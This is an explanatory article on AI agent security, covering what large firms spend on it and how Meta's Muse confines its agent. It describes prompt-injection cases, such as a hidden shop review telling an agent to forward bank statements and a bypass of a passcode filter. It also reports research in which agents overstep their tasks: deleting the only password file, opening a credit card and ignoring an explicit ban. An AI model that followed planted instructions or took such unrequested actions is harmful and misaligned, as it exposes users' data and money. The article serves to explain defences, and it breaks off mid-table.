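# Security spending on AI agents by large technology firms, and how much protection agents need

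## What AI agents do and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a person's behalf over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Agents now read mail, book travel, fill in forms and pay for things. The companies that sell them say they take the risks seriously. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that it was continuing to invest heavily in making its products safe. How much protection this investment should buy depends on what an agent can do and how it fails.

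*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a research review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), defines an agent by a cycle. The system receives a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through its tools, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating this until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. The definition also includes the fact that people check on the system far less often than it acts, which matters a good deal for security.

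### One errand, step by step

A woman gives an agent access to her mailbox and a payment card and types, "Buy me the running shoes I bought last year, same size, for under $120." That access includes credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder into an account. The model first produces a request to a tool, in this case ordinary software that searches the mailbox for last year's receipt. The software returns some text, and the model picks out the brand and size. The model then produces a request to a web browser, which returns prices. The agent picks a shop, puts the shoes in the basket, fills in the address and card number, and reads the confirmation page. This might take twenty turns of the loop, and the buyer doesn't need to watch any of them.

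Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single turn like this:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the language model and $a_t$ is the action it takes at step $t$. The user's request is $p$, the record of all earlier actions and their results is $Tr_{t-1}$, and $M_t$ is whatever the agent has stored from previous tasks. The wavy sign means that the model draws its action from a range of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different actions. Most of the security problem comes from the inputs to the right of the bar, because the model works from the user's request together with the text of every email and web page the agent has opened since.

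### Planted instructions

Suppose someone has left a review on the shop's page in type too pale for most people to notice. The reviewer has written that shopping assistants must confirm the buyer's identity by forwarding her latest bank statement to a certain address. The agent reads this along with the price, and may then go back to the mailbox, find the statement and send it.

Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the agent follows as if its user had written it. In one hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to deal with her overnight mail, and one of the messages tricks it into sending her bank statements to the attacker. The planted text can also take effect later. In another of OpenAI's hypothetical examples, which CyberScoop reported, a planted email sits in the inbox until the user asks for an out-of-office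 reply, and the agent sends a letter of resignation instead.

Language models cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the data they process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older one. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. Attackers found that they could type SQL into a field on a web page and the database would run it as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. The fix works because databases can handle commands and data separately. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark some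 text as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully solved.

David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for him. The reviewer on the shoe page cannot open the buyer's mailbox himself, but he can get in through her agent. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". To judge the possible damage, he suggests asking what is the worst an attacker could do if he held the agent's tools himself. In the shoe buyer's case, he could reach everything in her mailbox and spend up to her card's limit. He could probably also get into several of her other accounts, since many websites reset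 forgotten passwords by email.

Ignoring every instruction on web pages would protect an agent from these attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from doing tasks such as buying shoes, where the checkout page tells the buyer to choose a width, tick a box, or enter a code. Siu and colleagues therefore define this kind of attack by two conditions that must both hold: the instruction comes from a source without authority, and the resulting action does not serve the user's goal. A filter that looks only at the wording will block some honest text and let some hostile text through. Their definition is hard to apply, as they acknowledge, because it requires knowing which text caused the model to act, and one can only infer that from the workings of a neural network.

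### Mistakes with no attacker

The agent can also make mistakes without the hostile review. If the mailbox holds two receipts for running shoes, the agent might read the one for the buyer's son and order the wrong size, even if it does every later step correctly. Or the payment page might stall just after the shop has charged the card. The agent gets an error message, assumes the payment failed and pays again, perhaps several times.

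Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two ways agents fail. The first is what they call "hallucination in action". A chatbot that makes something up misleads its reader, but an agent acts on the invention, by calling a service that does not exist or deleting the wrong file, and an early error spoils the steps that build on it. Agents also get stuck retrying a failed step without changing their approach, and they are bad at giving up or asking a person for help. Syed and colleagues' illustrations include a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software and an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

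Defences against attackers do not help the woman with three pairs of shoes, because no attacker was involved. Testing helps, but less than it would with ordinary software. Six government agencies from five countries point out in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical, so one successful purchase is only weak evidence that the next will go well.

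### Going beyond the task

Suppose instead that the shoes cost $135 everywhere. The agent finds that one shop takes 15 percent off for holders of its credit card. It applies for the card in the buyer's name, using personal details from her mail, and gets the shoes for $114.75. No attacker was involved, and in a narrow sense the agent made no mistake, since it bought the right shoes within her price limit, but it also opened a credit account that she never asked for.

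Researchers call this overreach, or overeagerness. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes it from scheming, in which a model pursues goals that differ from its user's. An overeager agent tries to do what the user wanted, but by means that a reasonable user would not expect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. Some of the seven were action overreach, such as telephoning an airport when the task did not call for it, and others were data overreach, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. The store card involves both, because the agent had to search the mail before it could apply.

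In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an action as overeager if the user's request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads something sensitive. They built 500 harmless programming tasks with opportunities to overstep, and tested four commercial and open-source agents on them in about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

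The rates varied more with the product than with the model inside it. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, did so in 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another. Qu and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents and ran them with the permission gate switched off, so these rates don't predict how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they suggest that overreach depends heavily on choices a vendor makes when building the product.

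The wording of a request also affects whether an agent oversteps. Qu and colleagues compared paired scenarios in which the request either did or did not state what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code never overstepped in the scenarios with that statement, but did in 17.1 percent of those without it, and people rarely think to include one. Even an explicit ban doesn't always stop an agent. Lim and Neo took real programming sessions and had another model continue them towards similar opportunities to overstep. One of the three models they tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3, kept bypassing the protection on files after being explicitly told not to, while the other two stopped. Most of the overreach they saw was mild, and few cases were severe.

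### What is at stake, and the basic protections

When a chatbot recommends the wrong shoes, the user can check the recommendation and ignore it. Syed and colleagues observe that an agent can turn the same error into an action that is difficult to reverse, and can repeat it before anyone notices. Consequential actions are those that are costly or hard to undo, such as making payments, sending messages, deleting files and changing passwords. A bank statement sent to a stranger, for example, cannot be taken back. The risk is greater because agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

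Stored credentials add a further risk, because anyone who controls the agent can act in its user's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, so nobody looks for the attacker until late. Agents can also harm people who have no connection to them. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a gym-booking agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

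Almost every agent on sale uses the same few protections. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs, which for the shoe errand would be one receipt and a card with a $120 limit. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A virtual machine is a computer created in software that shares hardware with others but should stay isolated from them. A classifier is a separate model that inspects inputs or actions and flags those that look like an attack. An approval prompt is a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it.

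Each safeguard leaves some risks uncovered. A sandbox keeps an agent away from files it does not need, but does not stop it from misusing a mailbox that the user has connected. An approval prompt would let the buyer stop the application for the store card, but only if the developers required one there and she reads it before tapping "yes". Vendors therefore combine safeguards. Muse, the personal agent in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), runs on its own virtual machine, uses passwords that are hidden from it, and requests approval before sending an email or buying anything.

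Security engineers call the risk that remains after all of this residual risk. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong basis for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. Syed and colleagues would match safeguards to the likely harm, using four tiers. The lowest covers looking up information, where errors are easy to catch, and the highest covers healthcare and critical infrastructure, where harm is irreversible. They put scheduling in the moderate tier and managing financial accounts in the high tier. Buying shoes is closer to the high tier than it sounds, because the agent has access to the user's card and mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter and tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which appears to rule out handing over a whole mailbox.

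The vendors leave much of the choice to their customers. Meta writes that each person "decides how much access it gets", and OpenAI puts its explanations of risk under the heading "Let users decide". But the vendor has already decided which actions need approval and what defences the agent has, and few customers can test either. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no say. How much protection should an agent have before it gets access to someone's mailbox and payment card? Should that be decided by the firm that sells it, the person who uses it, a government, or the people who bear the loss when it fails?

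## What the large firms spend, and what the figures count

Sheasha (2026), a vice-president in the Meta division behind the AI agent Muse, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that most of the effort on the project went into the design and engineering that make the agent operate more safely. He is in a position to know, but the total is unknown, so his statement doesn't show how much Meta spent. OpenAI's statement that it continues to invest heavily doesn't give an amount either.

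For 2026, the sums that companies and market analysts label as AI security range from about $100 million to $49 billion, but very little of that money goes to protecting consumers' agents. Businesses spend some of it on products that guard their own AI systems. A much larger share goes to ordinary security software that uses AI, and most of the rest is credit that AI firms give other organisations to spend on the firms' own models.

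### Products that protect AI

The research company Gartner (2026) forecasts that organisations worldwide will spend $2.8 billion on "securing AI" in 2026, 83 percent more than in 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. Securing AI is Gartner's name for the market in products that protect AI systems themselves, agents included. It divides the market like this:

| Segment | Typical use | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
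|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protecting software built on AI models | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | Limiting which AI services staff use, and with what data | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | Keeping track of an organisation's AI systems and applying its policies to them | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | Checking and routing traffic between programs and AI models | 251 | 429 |
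| Other | | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | | 2,835 | 4,783 |

"Other" makes up 48 percent of the 2026 total, and no segment covers agents alone. Spending to protect agents could be most of the $2.8 billion or a small part of it.

Gartner's forecast counts payments by customers. It would include the price of a gateway that a bank buys to monitor the agents its staff use, but not the salaries of Meta engineers who write a classifier for Muse, because those are Meta's own costs. The forecast therefore leaves out the work that matters most to people with consumer agents, who are unlikely to buy a gateway and depend on the protection the vendor has built in.

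Gartner expects businesses to adopt these products faster as the products become more reliable, and forecasts a market of almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast therefore depends on the products improving. Gartner also sells advice to technology vendors, which is another reason for some caution about the later figures.

### Security products that use AI

Gartner has another category with a confusingly similar name, AI-amplified security, which covers ordinary security products with AI built in, such as a firewall that uses a model to spot unusual traffic. In a forecast for Australia, Gartner (2026) lists real-time threat detection and automated responses that contain a breach quickly as examples. A bank that buys such a firewall adds to the category's total even if it has never used an agent.

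Spending on AI-amplified security is about 17 times as large as spending on securing AI. *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (Software Strategies Blog, 2026), an industry analyst's reading of Gartner's detailed reports, puts it at $48.5 billion in 2026 and $204.5 billion in 2030. Gartner counts this money as part of total information security spending, not as an addition to it. When a company replaces an old firewall with one that contains AI, the category grows by the price of the new firewall, even if the company's security budget stays the same.

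The two categories are easy to mix up. Gartner's forecast of all AI spending has a line for AI cybersecurity that reaches $220.9 billion in 2030. This is exactly the sum of the $204.5 billion Gartner expects for AI-amplified security and the $16.4 billion it expects for securing AI, so 93 percent of the total would go to something other than protecting AI.

Some AI-amplified spending will add to the number of agents that need protection. Gartner expects 10 percent of organisations to use autonomous agents for network security without human oversight by 2029, up from under 1 percent in 2026. Buying these agents counts as security spending, but an agent with the authority to rewrite a company's firewall rules needs protection itself.

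### The whole security budget

Gartner now forecasts $247.5 billion in spending on all information security in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. Software accounts for $126.9 billion of this, services such as consulting for $93.5 billion, and network security for $27.0 billion. A year earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast $240 billion for 2026. Software Strategies Blog gives a total of $276.1 billion for 2027.

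Gartner's forecasts put spending on securing AI at 1.1 percent of the total in 2026, 1.7 percent in 2027 and 4.4 percent in 2030. Between June and September, Gartner lowered its 2026 total by $788 million solely because exchange rates had changed. That reduction is more than a quarter of what it expects organisations to spend on securing AI this year.

Some of the other 99 percent of spending also protects agents, so the 1.1 percent share does not show that organisations neglect them. Gartner predicts that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control and prompt injection. Companies have bought access-control products for decades. A bank that already restricts what each employee's account can open can restrict an agent's account in much the same way, perhaps at little extra cost. The 1.1 percent also includes products for chatbots and other AI systems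 that never take an action, so the true share spent on protecting agents could be higher or lower.

It is more informative to compare security spending with what organisations spend on the agents themselves. Gartner puts spending on agents inside business software at $88.2 billion in 2025 and about $1 trillion in 2030. Its growth rate for spending on securing AI implies a total of about $1.55 billion in 2025, or 1.8 percent of the spending on agents. The share for 2030 is 1.6 percent. Gartner built these forecasts separately, and the price of an agent may already include some protection, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the forecasts show no sign that spending on protection will grow faster than spending on agents.

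### Credits for defenders

OpenAI commits $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) to help water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and similar organisations find and fix flaws in their systems. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders access to its cybersecurity models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI also includes training and technical support in the commitment, but does not give separate amounts for these and the credit.

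Credit can cost the company that gives it much less than the face value. Suppose a water utility uses Daybreak for work that would cost $100,000 at the normal price, and OpenAI spends $30,000 on the computing. If OpenAI gives the work away, it can report a $100,000 contribution that cost it $30,000. If it charges half price, it can report a $50,000 contribution and still take in $20,000 more than it spent on computing.

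The example uses invented costs, but the discount is real. OpenAI gives verified government bodies 50 percent off Daybreak Blue, the version for common defensive work. They pay the standard price for Daybreak Red, which covers more sensitive work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. When it announced the billion, OpenAI did not explain how it values the subsidies.

The sum is also a target, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months of the announcement on 3 September. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. If OpenAI publishes how much defenders have used by March 2027, that will be a better figure than the pledge. The credit can still help those who get it. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credit, access and technical help, and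 says that teams used it to develop patches while the water kept running. Such help might be worth far more to a small utility than it costs OpenAI to provide.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a similar programme in April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two groups that work on the security of open-source software, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the same split.

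Glasswing therefore includes $25 of credit for every dollar of cash. Once the credits end, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens if the input were free. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which could all afford to pay, so for them the credit works rather like a free trial.

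Neither programme pays directly for protecting agents, but both may help indirectly, because the recipients use the models to look for flaws in operating systems, browsers and old code. Each Muse agent runs on a Linux virtual machine. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, which summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media, links at least one flaw that Meta dealt with before launch to the Linux code for virtual machines. Glasswing's early results included a set of Linux flaws that would let an attacker go from ordinary access to complete control of a machine. Fixing flaws like these makes every agent that relies on Linux a little safer, including those of Anthropic's competitors, but nobody would count the cost as spending on agent security.

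### Spending on data centres and servers

The largest sums go to building AI rather than securing it. Meta (2026) reported $34.91 billion of capital expenditures (purchases of long-lasting assets) in the third quarter and expects $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. The money goes largely to data centres and the computers inside them. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) describes the spending as a bet on AI, though Meta's servers also run its social networks and advertising.

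| 2026 account | Amount | For each dollar on securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| All information security (Gartner) | $247.5 billion | $87 |
| Capital spending by Meta alone | $135–145 billion | $48–51 |
| AI-amplified security (Gartner) | $48.5 billion | $17 |
| Securing AI (Gartner) | $2.8 billion | $1 |
| Daybreak pledge, over six months (OpenAI) | $1 billion | 35 cents |
| Glasswing credits and cash (Anthropic) | up to $104 million | 4 cents |

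At its third-quarter rate, Meta's capital spending exceeds Gartner's figure for worldwide spending on AI security about every eight days. Meta's figure covers building, while Gartner's covers what customers spend to protect systems that somebody else has usually built, so the gap alone doesn't show neglect.

Some of Meta's capital spending is also security spending. Each Muse user's agent works in a separate virtual machine, which is also a safeguard and needs its own storage and processing power. Meta's classifiers need servers too. If 1 percent of Meta's capital budget paid for this isolation and checking, that would be about $1.4 billion, or half of Gartner's figure for the whole world. The real share may be much smaller or larger, and a small error in estimating it would greatly change the ratio of security spending to construction spending.

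### What company accounts show

Meta's published accounts don't help much with this guess. The highlights of its third-quarter results list total costs of $51.61 billion, a legal charge of $9.89 billion, capital spending and a headcount of 66,775, but no separate amount for the security of Muse. Meta's full accounts group operating costs by function, such as research and development or marketing. Meta would ordinarily count the pay of an engineer who works on Muse's security under research and development, along with the pay of one who adds features.

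American law does not require companies to disclose more. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 cybersecurity rules require listed companies to describe how they manage the risk and to report serious incidents, but not to say what they spend. A company that wanted to publish a figure for agent security would have to decide how much of the cost of each virtual machine to count as security and how much as part of the product, and it could double its reported spending by changing that decision.

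### Bounties, engineers and acquisitions

Bug bounties, which reward outside researchers for reporting security flaws, are one of the few places where a firm puts a price on a particular failure of its agent. Meta offers up to $300,000 for a flaw in Muse and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions. The average award was about $19,000. One researcher received $300,000, a quarter of the total, for a login flaw in test machines that Meta fixed about four months before launch. Two other awards were $90,000 each. The 59 awards that Meta did not describe in detail averaged about $11,000.

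The Muse bounties are large by Meta's standards. Meta (2025) reported paying over $4 million that year for flaws in all its products, so the bounties for Muse alone equal almost a third of a normal year's total. By May 2026, Meta had paid $28 million since its programme began. More than 10 million people used Muse in its first six weeks, according to The Business Times, so the Muse bounties come to only about 12 cents a user.

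The maximum awards give some idea of how Meta ranks different harms. Meta's *Payout guidelines*, in a version from before the Muse programme opened to the public, offer up to $130,000 for taking over a Facebook or Instagram account and up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling". Meta doesn't define that term, which may cover something narrower than prompt injection. For a prompt injection in Muse, Meta offers $130,000, the same as the guidelines' maximum for an account takeover. This seems about right, given how much an agent can reach.

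Other firms' maximum rewards vary widely. Apple offers up to $2 million for a chain of flaws that could achieve what mercenary spyware does, and more than $5 million with bonuses. Google's AI programme offers up to $20,000, according to a headline in SecurityWeek. Apple's figure probably reflects what spyware makers would pay for the same flaws, so the gap doesn't show that Apple cares a hundred times as much as Google. Firms also spend nothing on a maximum reward until somebody earns it.

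Staff time is likely to cost far more than bounties. Anthropic has moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is only an assumption, they cost $75 million a year, more than 60 times what Meta has paid in Muse bounties. But not all of that is spending on agent security, because reliability engineers keep a service running, which does little to stop a planted instruction. Published figures also leave out some staff time. UNN reports that several groups of security specialists at Meta worked nights and weekends to fix flaws before Muse's launch.

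Acquisitions are even harder to interpret. In March 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, whose products find weaknesses in cloud systems. The price is 11 times Gartner's figure for securing AI in 2026. Some of Wiz's customers run agents in the cloud and presumably benefit, but Google was mainly buying a cloud-security business with its customers and revenue. The payment went to Wiz's owners and did not itself make any agent safer. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, is much more relevant to agents. Gartner expects more deals of this sort, as large security companies buy start-ups to fill gaps in what they sell.

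Software Strategies Blog mentions $3.6 billion of venture funding for "agentic AI security startups", which could mean companies that protect agents or companies whose agents protect networks. The blog uses the phrase while discussing AI-amplified security, so at least some of the money probably went to the second kind.

Older pledges are no easier to check. After a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged to spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years, and Google pledged $10 billion over the same period, which ended in August 2026. To check whether the firms kept their pledges, an outsider would need their security spending for every year since, which the disclosure rules don't require them to publish. The outsider would also need to know what the firms would have spent anyway. Microsoft's pledge covered security products that it sells, so ordinary product development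 could count towards it. Both firms made their pledges before ChatGPT existed, so readers could learn little about agent security from the totals even if the firms published full accounts.

### From money to protection

Even if Meta published a complete and honest figure for its security spending on Muse, a doubling of that figure the following year would not show that Muse had become safer. Meta might have hired better engineers, but it might also have twice as many users, each needing a virtual machine that Meta pays for, or it might have spent the money cleaning up after a breach. Similarly, a rise in bounty payments could mean that the agent has more flaws, that more researchers are looking for them, or that Meta has raised its rewards.

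Spending per user doesn't reliably show how well users are protected. Once engineers have written a rule that blocks a certain attack, using it to protect ten million people costs little more than protecting ten thousand, so spending per user can fall without any loss of safety. But where staff investigate suspicious activity by hand, each user gets less protection if the number of staff stays the same while the number of users grows tenfold.

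The effect of a particular payment is also hard to judge. Meta paid one of its $90,000 awards for an attack in which a web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that Meta provides no independent check of this result and no false-positive rate, the share of harmless material the classifiers wrongly flag. The award was probably money well spent, since Meta learned of the attack from somebody who wanted to report it, but outsiders can't infer from its size how often the next attack will work.

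Customers can waste money too. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, fewer than a quarter said their organisations used generative AI for cybersecurity, while more than 60 percent were testing or planning it. Gartner warns that, without a clear strategy, many of these projects will be superficial and short-lived because executives demanded them before anyone had established a need. A product abandoned after six months adds as much to that year's spending total as one used well.

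Some of the most useful protection costs almost nothing. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, the product that stopped to ask before continuing seldom overstepped. Such questions are cheap to add, but they make the agent slower and more annoying to use. A vendor could also bar its agent from changing passwords or moving money between accounts. This would require hardly any security spending, and might even reduce it, but the vendor would have a less useful agent to sell.

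## The case for containing the agent and accepting some risk

Companies that sell agents don't claim that their agents will always do the right thing. Sheasha writes that any agent like Muse will make mistakes, and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed Muse assuming that it may be under attack, and tried to limit the damage it could do.

The argument for selling such an agent is that nobody knows how to build a language model that never errs and never follows a planted instruction, so a company that waited for one might never sell anything. People who wanted an agent would use whatever they could get, including OpenClaw, which many people run on their own computers. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal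 AI agent* (2026). An agent that works on a separate machine has access to fewer of the user's files.

Banks accept a similar risk with payment cards. They issue cards knowing that thieves will steal some, because they can cap the loss, watch for unusual payments and cancel a card within minutes. The makers of agents hope to make their risk similarly manageable by combining several imperfect protections that can stop a mistake before it causes harm.

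### How layers combine

Suppose that a planted instruction must get past $n$ protections before it does any harm. Its chance of success is

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where each $q$ is the chance that a protection fails when all those before it have already failed. To take invented numbers, a classifier might miss one attack in ten, the model might follow one in five of those it misses, and the user might approve one in ten of the resulting actions. One attack in 500 would then succeed, although no single protection is very good.

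The total loss also depends on the number of attacks and the cost of each. If ten million users each encountered one poisoned page a year, 20,000 attacks would succeed. They would cost $1 million at $50 each, or $100 million at $5,000 each. This is why the makers work so hard to limit what a misled agent can reach, as well as to stop it from being misled.

The calculation is weak because the protections may fail together. Text that gets past a classifier because it looks like a shop's ordinary checkout directions may fool the model and the user for the same reason. If the model followed half of the attacks that the classifier missed, and the user approved half of the resulting actions, one attack in 40 would succeed instead of one in 500. Layers help most when they work in different ways, because beating one then teaches an attacker little about how to beat the next.

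### The virtual machine and the container

Muse's outermost layer is the virtual machine that each user gets in Meta's cloud. It has a browser, storage and enough processing power to run programs the agent writes, and the user's app connects to it directly. It also holds the user's files and the credentials for every service they connect. Some data leaves the machine because the language model runs elsewhere. If an attacker takes over one user's agent, the separation between machines should stop the attacker from reaching other users' agents.

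Meta divides each virtual machine into two parts, which Sheasha describes as isolated security domains. The inner part is a container that holds the agent, the user's working files and any programs the agent runs. The safety software and the more sensitive data are outside the container.

The container has its own administrator account, which Linux calls root. Root can normally do anything on a machine, but Linux treats the container's root as an ordinary user outside the container. An attacker who gained full control of the container still could not switch off the safety software. Meta also blocks programs in the container from making some requests to the operating system. For example, they cannot change the machine's network settings or use the privilege that lets one program inspect the memory of others.

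A container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* explains that containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on, while each virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program inside a container take over the machine outside it. In Muse, an attacker who escaped the container this way would reach the part that holds one user's credentials, but would also have to break out of the virtual machine to reach anyone else. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw in that outer barrier that could have exposed sensitive internal Meta databases.

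### Classifiers that the agent cannot switch off

One of the services outside the container runs a separate set of models and classifiers. They check the main language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and for dangerous requests from users. Because they run outside the container, neither the agent nor a program it has downloaded should be able to disable them.

Meta's Muse also redacts one-time passcodes from emails. Many websites email these codes to confirm a user's identity, so an agent that reads the mail could leak them to an attacker. A researcher found that specially formatted text could get a code past the filter, and Meta paid one of its $90,000 bounties for the finding, according to eWEEK.

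### Passwords the agent never sees

Muse can log in to a shop without having access to the password. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article, describes a separate program that holds the real passwords and access tokens in storage the model cannot read. The agent works with surrogates, stand-ins that are useless anywhere else. Just before the agent's request goes to the shop, the program replaces the surrogate with the real credential. Meta extends this protection to passwords the user types into Muse's browser.

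Other companies use the same method. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) explains that a developer who puts an ordinary access token inside the sandbox has to trust that nobody will break in and that the agent will not leak the token by accident. Cloudflare's software adds the token after the request has left the sandbox, so the token is never inside to be stolen or leaked.

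Payments follow a similar pattern. Stripe's Link service generates a card number that works once, for a purchase the user has approved, and the agent never handles the real card. A thief who copied the number after the purchase couldn't use it.

Hiding a password from an agent prevents its theft, but the agent can still misuse the account, for example by sending the wrong email. The protection still matters a good deal, because a thief with a stolen password can use it from his own computer for months, while an attacker who has misled Muse can act only through Muse, under its remaining checks, until the user disconnects the account.

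### The Sentinel and the approval prompt

All of Muse's traffic to the outside world passes through a program that Meta calls the Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. The Sentinel allows each action Muse attempts, blocks it or asks the user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and, if it finds none, asks the user for approval.

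The user sets many of these policies herself. She can let Muse read her mail but not send any, and she can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. For the shoe errand, a careful user might allow Muse to read her mail for an hour and make a single purchase. These limits put least privilege into practice, but only if she takes the trouble to set them.

Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a language model makes at least some of its decisions. If so, an attacker might be able to mislead it too. Sheasha claims only that Muse cannot override the Sentinel. An agent that has gone wrong would therefore need either the Sentinel or the user to approve a bad action.

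Meta requires approval for emails and purchases, but not for every step. Its executives told Axios that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex, so Muse does not ask again before carrying out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, points out that an agent that must wait for approval also works only as fast as its user responds. Meta shows users a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, which can help them notice errors.

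### One poisoned page

The shoe-buying example shows what each layer is supposed to stop after Muse opens the page with the planted review, which contains a request for the buyer's bank statement.

The classifiers inspect the text on its way to the language model. They may recognise an instruction aimed at an assistant, which would end the attack. If they miss it, the model may still treat the review as something to read and carry on looking for the right size, because Meta trained it to follow instructions over long tasks while staying aware of prompt injection.

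Suppose that both fail and Muse goes to look for the statement. It would probably find one, because she connected the mailbox so that Muse could search it. The virtual machine and the container wouldn't help, since the statement is already within the agent's reach. They help against more ambitious attacks. If the review told Muse to download a program that takes over the machine, the program would run inside the container. If it told Muse to copy her mail password, Muse could copy only a surrogate.

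The email with the statement must then get past the Sentinel. If she has let Muse read her mail but not send any, the Sentinel has grounds to block it. Otherwise her phone shows a request to email a bank statement to a stranger. She was expecting a question about shoes, so she will probably refuse if she reads it. If she taps "yes" out of habit, or if a standing permission covers the email, the stranger receives the statement.

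A dishonest shop would have an easier route. Its checkout page could include a box for "proof of funds", and Muse might fill in the buyer's bank balance along with her address. The Sentinel would need to notice that one answer did not belong in a form that Muse has to complete anyway, for a shop the buyer had chosen. She would then receive a request to approve the right shoes at the right price. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (2026), the software developer Peter James describes a similar problem with what Muse can send over an authorised route. Muse sent 6.8 gigabytes of its own system files to his Google Drive because he asked it to, though he did not show that anything had escaped from the container.

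Muse has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can act in the outside world. Meta's own "Rule of Two", published in 2025, advises against giving an agent all three abilities without human supervision, so Muse's safety depends heavily on the user's approval by phone.

### How other companies divide the work

Most of the large firms now use some of the same safeguards, but they differ in where they put the main barrier and which decisions they leave to a person.

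| Product | What confines the agent | What checks its actions | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | A virtual machine for each user, with a container inside | Classifiers, and the Sentinel on all outgoing traffic | Setting permissions; approving emails and purchases |
| Chrome's agent (Google) | Limits on which websites it can read or use | A second model that can veto each action | Approving purchases, messages and logins |
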